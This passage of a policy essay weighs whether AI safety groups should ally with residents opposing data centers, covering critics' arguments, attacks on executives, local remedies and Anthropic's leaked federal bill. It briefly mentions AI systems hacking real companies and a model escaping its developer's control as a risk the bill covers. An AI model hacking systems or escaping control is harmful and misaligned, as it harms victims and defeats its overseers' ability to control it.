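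Local opponents also come from both parties. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere* (Ruddock, 2026) repeats a description of the opposition as "the most bipartisan issue since beer," and most of the places that voted against data centers in November had voted Republican in 2024. Allies from both parties would be useful in the next Congress. Democrats won control in the midterms, but a safety bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

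The fame of technology executives may help hold such a coalition together. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Spotlight PA (2026) that nobody can name the head of Exxon Mobil, whereas many people see the leaders of technology companies as villains. A farmer and a safety researcher can distrust Sam Altman for different reasons but both want someone outside OpenAI to check its work.

In *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech* (The Guardian, 2026), Astra Taylor and Saul Levin argue that blocking data centers is leverage for winning democratic control over AI. Local governments can refuse the physical sites that AI companies need for computing power, while almost nobody outside the companies can refuse a new model.

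The backlash may also have made people more receptive to warnings about extinction. Fortune (2026) argues that when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, there was no public backlash to help spread his message. By September 2026, senators as different as Sanders and Ted Cruz were discussing the danger. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but over those three years AI also became far more capable, and AI systems hacked real companies. Those events could have made people more receptive even without opposition to data centers.

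### The case against an alliance

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued against building a popular movement, partly because safety groups often need to change their demands as the technology changes. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, would soon have needed a new demand, and supporters can see such a change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths fall. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so AI safety leaders would struggle to justify a similar change.

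Leicht expects more popular causes, such as opposition to technology companies in general, to take over a movement like this. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) shows how that could happen. It welcomes resistance to data centers as the start of a working-class movement against "Big Tech billionaires." Some of that movement's goals would help with safety, but a publicly owned company could still build an AI that nobody can control.

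His next objection is that organizing opposition could make the public support safety groups already have look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so partly because the opposition looked genuine. If safety funders had organized it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it. This argument is weaker against joining the opposition to data centers, which grew without safety groups. But money from safety funders could still damage the residents' credibility. The Snyders might be better off without it, because a developer could tell a county board that the residents were working for a national campaign.

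Leicht also fears that officials will hold safety experts responsible for what protesters do. He notes research on the radical flank effect, in which forceful activists help moderates on the same side, but only if the public sees the two as clearly separate. That would favor Carson's approach over a formal alliance. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on AI-generated images of child abuse.

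McCoy calls this attitude "anti-politics." He says that Congress will pass something on AI anyway, and that organized groups will shape it whether or not safety advocates are among them. This is only partly an objection to Leicht's narrow groups, since they are organized too. McCoy and Leicht disagree mainly about whether safety groups that need larger allies to pass a bill could keep their own demand in it.

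An alliance could also tie AI safety to one party. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* accepts that Sanders is sincere about AI safety but criticizes the data center moratorium. A reader objected that the bill opens with quotations about job loss and extinction, and the author replied that Sanders's public statement had led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs. The March press release puts safe AI first in its list of conditions, but Ocasio-Cortez's remarks begin with surveillance, deepfakes and electric bills. The left is also divided. Merchant says that Sanders's warnings about extinction were "alienating among certain people on the labor left."

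*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from an online forum, suggests that safety groups should take political positions that their mission requires, such as regulating computing power, and stay out of everything else. This rule is hard to apply to data centers because they contain the computing power. A safety group could follow it by supporting a limit on the largest training sites and staying neutral on noise.

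Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI and has spent more than a year disputing claims about data centers' environmental harm, objects to an alliance with local opponents on grounds of honesty. AI safety groups already ask people to believe something extraordinary, he argues, so they must not repeat false statistics about water. He also thinks that dislike of data centers encourages people to dismiss AI as useless, when safety groups need them to see how capable it is. He admits he may have adopted these views because they suit his own position, and he says he knows of no safety group that spreads the false statistics.

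Safety groups have good reason not to repeat false claims, but some local claims are true, such as the one about Google's heavy water use in Botetourt. A safety group could help residents there get accurate figures without misleading anyone about data centers in general.

Masley also worries that voters may see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants to regulate dangerous models. Legislators who have passed a moratorium may then feel they have dealt with the issue. But legislators who have voted against the industry once may also find it easier to do so again. Comparing what states did about AI models before and after they restricted data centers would help show which effect is stronger, though most of the restrictions are too recent. Safety groups that ally with local opponents would also face the resistance dilemma, because the local vetoes they strengthen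 could later block projects they support.

### Attacks on executives and officials

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence." Within 48 hours police arrested two other people over a shooting at the house. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and police released them while the investigation continued.

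By July, violent threats against AI companies were rising, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026). *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that local officials have received threats over data centers too, and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. An arrest at a meeting isn't necessarily evidence of violence, since police can remove someone for refusing to stop speaking.

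The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cut ties with Sherman over recordings in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. It had hired him as director of public engagement a little over two weeks earlier. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. His case shows how an alliance could damage a safety group's credibility, since the person best at reaching a wide audience may also say things that alarm officials.

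Transformer suggests that a broad movement could reduce violence by giving angry people something useful to do. It points out that decades of climate activism have led to fewer attacks than one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably made people violent. The comparison is fair, but the man arrested in April had already found an organized group that opposed violence. A larger movement would give more people a peaceful outlet, but it would also include more people whom nobody knows well. There have been too few attacks to show which effect is larger.

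### Whether blocked projects move elsewhere

Masley thinks local opposition mostly changes where companies build data centers. If he is right, an alliance with local opponents would do little to slow AI, although it could still bring political support. The usual example is Matthews, North Carolina, where a developer withdrew its plan and then proposed a data center about 100 miles away in Stokes County. A reader of Understanding AI questioned whether the two were the same project. The Matthews site was 120 acres, while the Stokes County plan covers 1,800 acres beside a coal power plant. If the developer would have proposed the Stokes County project anyway, the opposition in Matthews prevented a data center rather than relocating it.

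There is no good estimate of how often projects move. According to Heatmap figures in the same article, developers canceled more than 25 projects, together worth over $50 billion, after local opposition in 2025. Tallies like this don't show what the developers built afterward. To measure relocation, a researcher would have to compare each company's total planned capacity before and after a cancellation.

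Refusing a site probably matters more if the site already has power. A company can easily find other land but may wait years for another large grid connection, so the refusal could cause a real delay even if the company eventually builds elsewhere.

Companies can also build abroad. OpenAI announced a large data center in the United Arab Emirates in 2025, but most US restrictions came later, in 2026, so they can't explain that decision. The export ban in Sanders's March bill would make moving abroad harder. Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy.

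### Whether local restrictions slow the most advanced AI

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who quotes this figure, adds that it assumes companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. If all 50 states passed the same ban and the delays simply added up, the total would be 250 to 500 hours, or roughly 10 to 21 days. A real national ban could cause a longer delay, because shortages would grow if it lasted for years. A company can make up for one missing campus by moving computers from customers to research, but not indefinitely.

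Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and Masley knows of no local restriction that has blocked any of them. He expects restrictions mainly to make AI slower and more expensive for customers while training continues. Restrictions could also make oversight harder if companies spread their computers among many smaller buildings, since inspectors can find a few large campuses more easily.

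Masley also infers from the companies' low spending on the issue that they aren't very worried. Newer evidence partly contradicts him. *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the technology investor SoftBank formed a lobbying group whose first job is to stop states from blocking AI data centers. The companies evidently think state restrictions would hurt them. But lobbying is cheap compared with a $20 billion campus, and they may be more worried about costs than about falling behind in research.

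Local restrictions have probably done very little to slow the most advanced AI. Miklian's study didn't find a clear effect even on construction in the counties that acted early. Safety groups therefore have more to gain from the opposition's votes than from the data centers it blocks. In Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), the legal scholar Aziz Huq reaches a similar conclusion about local campaigns and looks to the states for steps toward national regulation. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) also calls for opponents to go further, for example by pushing for taxes on AI computation.

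### Whether local opponents come to support safety rules

If safety groups mainly want votes, they need local opponents to support safety rules as well as moratoria. Masley points to a Heatmap poll in which people explained in their own words why they opposed data centers, and very few gave reasons that an AI safety group would give. But people can support safety rules without bringing them up unprompted. About two thirds of adults in the Annenberg surveys wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, so many opponents of data centers probably already agree with safety groups, though they may care more about their water.

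The same surveys offer a weak test of whether people who turn against data centers come to want more regulation of AI. The share of adults who wanted more regulation held steady as opposition rose, which makes large-scale conversion over a few months unlikely. But the new opponents were only 12 in every 100 adults. If a quarter of them had come to want more regulation, the share would have risen by 3 points, which surveys of this size can't reliably detect.

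SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, is one group that moved from its own grievance to supporting a safety bill. It went on strike over AI in 2023 and the next year endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed. But the actors were already objecting to what AI could do, which is closer to the safety groups' concern than a dispute over a well is.

Safety groups could test this themselves. They could find 40 residents' groups willing to host a speaker on AI risk, send speakers to 20 chosen at random, and have the others wait a year. Before the second 20 heard the talk, an independent pollster could ask members of all 40 whether they had contacted a legislator about AI safety. The most useful answers would come from towns where the data center dispute was already over, because residents there would no longer need the safety groups' help.

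## Which demands and reforms answer which objection

Any remedy that an alliance of safety groups and residents requests from officials can work as intended without changing anyone's mind. A data center might stay within a water limit for ten years while the farmers who asked for the limit still oppose the building. The table separates whether a remedy works from whether it changes minds.

| Objection | Remedy | Evidence that it delivered | Evidence that it answered the objection |
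|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from the decision | Disclosure, early notice, longer comment periods | Residents saw the contracts while officials could still refuse | Fewer people oppose the same project on the same terms |
| Local harm | Enforceable limits on water, noise and generators | Meters show that the company stays within the limits | People who feared that harm drop their opposition |
| Unfair sharing of costs and benefits | Rules on who pays for the grid, negotiated benefits | The company pays what it owes, on time | People who called the deal unfair accept it |
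| AI itself | Rules on AI development | Companies change how they build or release models | People who dislike AI oppose data centers less, though local terms are the same |

### Disclosure, notice and comment periods

The AI Now Institute wants local governments to reject any data center application that leaves out the expected water use, energy use, noise, emissions or tax breaks, or the name of any company involved. It also wants them to mail notice of hearings to every household and alert neighboring communities that share the water supply or grid. But some developers apply before they have a tenant, so they may not know how much power or water the tenant will need.

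A longer comment period helps only if officials can still say no when it begins, so extra days to comment on an air permit do little for someone who wanted the county to refuse the rezoning.

*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), from the climate consultancy Carbon Direct, makes the most detailed case for openness in 2026. It examines 46 projects that local opposition had stopped or stalled since January 2024, seven of them closely. Lack of transparency was the leading argument in four of the seven, and Gutierrez concludes that process is the dominant complaint. That gives procedure a bigger role than Adhikari's counts from local meetings do. But the study includes no projects that went ahead, many of which were probably just as secretive, so it can't show that openness would have saved any of the 46. Complaints about resources, especially water, also came up in nearly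 every case.

One of the seven shows the limits of a ban on NDAs. In Monroe County, Georgia, the NDA at issue turned out to concern a different project, and the county had publicly refused to sign it. Commissioners still rejected the rezoning 5 to 0 in August 2025, in front of several hundred residents.

### Limits on water, noise and bills

A limit has to apply when the harm occurs. Sara Kassir, who leads research policy at a Caltech center, points out that annual water totals can hide the weeks that matter most (Kassir, *A Question of Fit*, 2026). In a hypothetical example, one data center draws 1 million gallons every day, or 365 million a year. Another draws 2.5 million a day on the 60 hottest days and a third of a million a day on the rest, or about 250 million a year. The second looks better under an annual limit, but it takes two and a half times as much water when wells are lowest.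 A daily limit that tightens during a drought would better address residents' worries about their wells.

Permit conditions on generators and noise need similar care. Companies run "backup" generators for tests and maintenance as well as in emergencies, so a permit should specify how many hours they may run, for what purposes and who checks. A noise limit should apply at night and after the company has built every phase. AI Now proposes monthly public reports on water and electricity, fines for violations and the power to revoke a permit. Officials may be reluctant to shut down a campus worth billions over a noise violation, so modest automatic fines could be a more credible threat than revocation.

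Enforceable terms can help with power bills too. A utility can charge the data center for new lines and substations and require minimum payments, so that other customers don't have to cover the cost if the company uses less power than it forecast. Kassir warns that a developer may pay for its own connection while the utility recovers the cost of wider upgrades from other customers. A large new customer can also change the price of electricity across the system, and Kassir finds no general rule for how much. So even if officials guarantee who pays for a substation, they can't honestly promise that bills won't rise.

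A proposed data center in San Marcos, Texas, failed to get the council supermajority it needed in August 2025, and the developer returned with stronger commitments on water use. In February 2026, after more than 130 public comments, the council still rejected the project 5 to 2. By April the city had restricted the use of drinking water for cooling. The developer's commitments may have been too weak or too late, or residents may not have believed them. Some people there also regard the river and aquifer as sacred, and a limit on water use may not answer that objection. Gutierrez's account doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and the council vote doesn't measure how many residents changed their minds.

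### Benefit agreements

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a community specific benefits, such as local jobs, road repairs or environmental protection. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), recommends these agreements because a community can enforce them. It also warns that the agreements depend on the community's bargaining power, so the places that most need a good agreement may get the worst ones.

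The 2026 evidence on these agreements is thin. Gutierrez writes that standard-form agreements negotiated late, under pressure from the permit process, "fail consistently," and recommends tailoring them to each community before the developer applies. This is plausible, since late offers can look like hush money. But every project in the study ran into trouble, so it could not have shown late agreements succeeding. Testing whether early agreements do better would require a list of signed agreements that includes those for data centers that opened with little opposition.

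The size of a benefit can also mislead. OpenAI's offer of $80 million to Effingham County was 0.4% of the data center's announced cost. A hypothetical county that taxed $4 billion worth of servers at 0.5% a year would collect $20 million annually. It would match the $80 million in four years, and the income would continue as long as the company kept replacing its servers. Kassir recommends comparing one-time payments with long-term tax revenue, and tying any concession made for jobs to the number of jobs actually created.

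Financial benefits may also win little support while people are worried about their bills. Kassir cites survey research in which telling people about property tax savings hardly raised support until they also heard that electricity rates had not risen. Kassir gives no figures, but the finding suggests that a county should settle who pays for the grid before it advertises a tax cut.

### Rules on AI development

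No single law would satisfy everyone who objects to AI itself. AI Now wants governments to pair data center rules with bans on harmful uses of AI, which would suit people worried about surveillance better than people worried about extinction.

Whether AI rules would reduce opposition to data centers is unknown. A pollster could begin to test this by telling a random half of a sample to imagine that Congress had passed a strict AI safety law, then asking everyone about the same local data center project. If the imagined law made no difference even to people who say they dislike AI, either they want a different law or they object mostly to the data center itself.

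### An invented town of 100 residents

Suppose that 35 of a town's 100 residents support a data center and 65 oppose it. Ten of the opponents would switch if the county opened up the process, even if the project stayed the same. Fifteen would switch if they got enforceable guarantees on water, noise and bills, even if the county had been secretive. Another ten would switch only if they got both, and the remaining 30 would not accept the project on any terms.

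| What the county does (invented numbers) | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 65 |
| Opens the process | 45 | 55 |
| Secures guarantees | 50 | 50 |
| Does both | 70 | 30 |

Doing both gains 35 supporters, ten more than the sum of the separate gains of 10 and 15. If a county opened the process, saw support rise only to 45 and concluded that nothing would work, it would miss those extra ten.

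Now suppose a safety group wants to slow the building of AI. At a public meeting, it hears some of the 30 firm opponents complain about NDAs and hidden water figures. They may be sincere, or they may be using the arguments that a council can act on. The group concludes that they want an open process, like the ten residents who would switch for one, and campaigns for disclosure and a new hearing. The county agrees, and support rises to 45, but the 30 firm opponents are as opposed as before. If the company then adds guarantees, support reaches 70.

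This could be good for the town, which would have a fairer process and better-protected wells. But the safety group would have helped the data center win a large majority, the opposite of what the group wanted.

The demand the group should have made depends on why the 30 refuse. If 12 of them object to AI itself, they might support a national safety law, and the group could have asked them to call their members of Congress. If the other 18 object to any industrial building on that land, only rejecting the project or moving it to a different site will satisfy them, and they may have no interest in AI policy.

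The group could make the reverse mistake and assume that all 65 opponents will never accept the project. If it demanded a permanent ban, it would represent only 30 of them. The other 35 would settle for less, and a developer who worked out what they wanted could split the coalition.

### How to find out what opponents want

The cheapest method is to ask people what would change their minds. An interviewer could describe an open process with the project unchanged, then guarantees with the process unchanged, then both, and ask opponents each time whether they would support the data center. The interviewer would need to stress what stays the same, because people may otherwise assume that a fair hearing would lead to a better project. Some opponents will say "never" as a bargaining position, and others will say a hearing would satisfy them because that sounds reasonable, then find that it doesn't.

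A survey experiment avoids some of this by showing each person only one of the four versions, chosen at random. In the invented town, support in the four groups would be about 35%, 45%, 50% and 70%. Reliably detecting the extra ten points from combining the two remedies would take roughly 730 people per group, so researchers would have to pool respondents from many towns.

Even a perfect experiment would not show how many residents fall into every group. The same four percentages would appear if five residents wanted only an open process, ten wanted only guarantees, five would accept either and 15 insisted on both. The experiment would still show that 30 refuse everything, as long as neither remedy drives anyone away. To tell the others apart, researchers would also need to question individuals.

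Interviewing the same residents before and after a real concession is a better test than asking them about a hypothetical one. If officials in the invented town published the contracts and held a proper hearing without changing the project, opposition should fall from 65 to 55. It could instead rise if the contracts revealed that the data center would use more water than people had guessed, but residents would then be reacting to new evidence of harm, not to the openness itself.

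A safety group can learn about the remaining opponents from a concession, even without a survey. After the county opened the process, the 30 firm opponents went from 46% to 55% of the opposition, so those who still come to meetings are more likely to be people no terms would satisfy.

### Objections to procedural remedies

More procedure can cause delay without creating trust. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, made this argument about federal agencies in *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019). Every required step takes staff time, gives opponents longer to organize and adds a possible reason for a court to throw out the decision. Bagley thinks that people trust an agency mainly when it seems capable, informed, prompt, responsive and fair, and that required procedures only sometimes help it seem that way. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without seeking public comment, yet 63% of Americans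 viewed it favorably in 2018. Applied to data centers, his argument suggests that a county might earn more trust by hiring a good hydrologist than by holding a third hearing.

But federal agencies often regulate companies, so delay there tends to protect industry. In a data center dispute, county officials are often helping the company, and delay can protect residents from a hurried contract. The Federal Reserve comparison is also weak, because interest rate decisions don't impose a nearby facility, such as a substation, on particular residents. Bagley accepts that formal procedures may increase an agency's legitimacy with individuals whose personal rights are at stake, and a neighbor with a well is closer to that position than a corporation fighting a regulation.

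His criticism does apply to some siting rules. Virginia's newspaper notice requirements brought down the Digital Gateway rezonings even though most of the plaintiffs knew about the hearing or took part in it. A rule that gives residents 90 days to read the contracts is easier to defend because it gives them new information.

Hearings also favor people with free evenings, confidence and lawyers. Bagley notes that industry dominates comments on federal rules, partly because the public lacks the money and technical knowledge to answer its figures. A similar imbalance may exist among residents. Only four of Gutierrez's 46 projects were in areas that rank in the top fifth nationally for their share of people of color, and only two were in the top fifth for low-income residents. If the projects had been spread evenly across the country's neighborhoods, about nine would have fallen in each group.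 Developers may have proposed fewer data centers in such places, but poorer communities may also lose these fights more often.

If so, a longer comment period would mostly benefit communities that already know how to use one. Paying for independent experts might help other communities more. In April 2025, supervisors in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, a low-income area, voted 6 to 1 to reject a data center and gas plant after an environmental law group released a Harvard study of the plant's health costs. Officials could also survey a random sample of residents, which would include people who can't attend a hearing.

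Kassir raises a different objection. She supports involving residents, but argues that the usual case for it, which emphasizes trust and legitimacy, overlooks what they know about the place. Outsiders can measure an aquifer, but they may not know which burdens a neighborhood has already taken on or which tradeoffs its people would accept. The Tucson property owner whose well serves four other properties had information of this kind. If Kassir is right, officials should hear from residents before the company settles on a site and cooling system, while what residents know can still change the plan.

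Residents can be wrong, and officials have to check their claims as they would a developer's. Using local knowledge also won't satisfy the people who want no data center at all. But Kassir's argument gives officials a reason to hold an early hearing even if it wins over nobody, because officials may learn from it which guarantees to ask for. In the invented town, that could be how the county reaches the ten residents who want both.

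### What safety groups say in local disputes

Arguments about water often work in local disputes, so safety groups will be tempted to use them. Masley's warning about false statistics is partly about honesty, but weak claims are also bad tactics. Whether a data center strains the water supply depends on the local source, the season and the cooling system, so a claim about one aquifer can be sound even when a claim that AI is draining the country's water is not. If the developer switches to recycled wastewater, a group that relied on the water argument has to drop its opposition or find a new argument, and officials will notice if it changes its argument.

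Speakers can also repeat false claims in good faith, as some probably did with the Oregon nitrate story. Safety groups could avoid most of these errors by quoting the local contract or permit and admitting what nobody has measured.

A different problem arises when a group that wants to stop AI presents its goal as consultation. Suppose a safety group asks for a hearing, gets a good one and still opposes the data center. Officials may decide that requests for hearings are a delaying tactic and refuse the next one. That would hurt residents who sincerely want a hearing, including the 20 people in the invented town for whom an open process matters. A group can avoid this by saying at the start that residents are entitled to a hearing and that it would oppose the project even after a perfect one.

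### Anthropic's private draft

People who want AI rules can also exclude others from writing them. Anthropic, an AI company with a reputation built on safety, gave congressional offices a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Anthropic builds the models that the bill would regulate, so it is not a safety group in the sense used here, but safety groups also draft legislation.

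In June, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also asked Congress not to override state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the narrow conditions under which the draft would let the government block a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override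 some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates were angry, mostly about these terms. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft set no standards for the independent evaluators, who could certify themselves, and required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. Hashim also found improvements, including better rules on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

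Anthropic's defense was that it had hidden very little. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the company had promoted the underlying ideas for months and had sent text to "a small number of congressional offices" because policymakers wanted to see the ideas as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But promoting the ideas did not disclose the bill's terms. Nobody could have learned from a general call for the power to block models how hard the draft would make it to use that power. Botetourt County's residents were in a similar position when they knew that Google was coming but not how much water it would take.

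Private drafting is common in Washington, and it is less serious than a county's vote on a secret contract, because Congress would still have had to debate the bill and vote on it in public. But an early draft can shape later bargaining, and Mowshowitz complains partly that Anthropic offered such a weak one as a "template or anchor." Releasing the draft earlier would not by itself have satisfied critics like him, who wanted a stronger bill.

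Within three days of the draft's publication, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. IHRB judges engagement by whether it changes outcomes. By that standard, a few days of public criticism achieved something, though how much depends on the new text. On December 7, chief executive Dario Amodei said he had not read the draft himself and his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If Anthropic had published the draft when it sent it to Congress, it would have lost some room to negotiate, but outsiders could have pointed out the same faults before lawmakers began working from the text.
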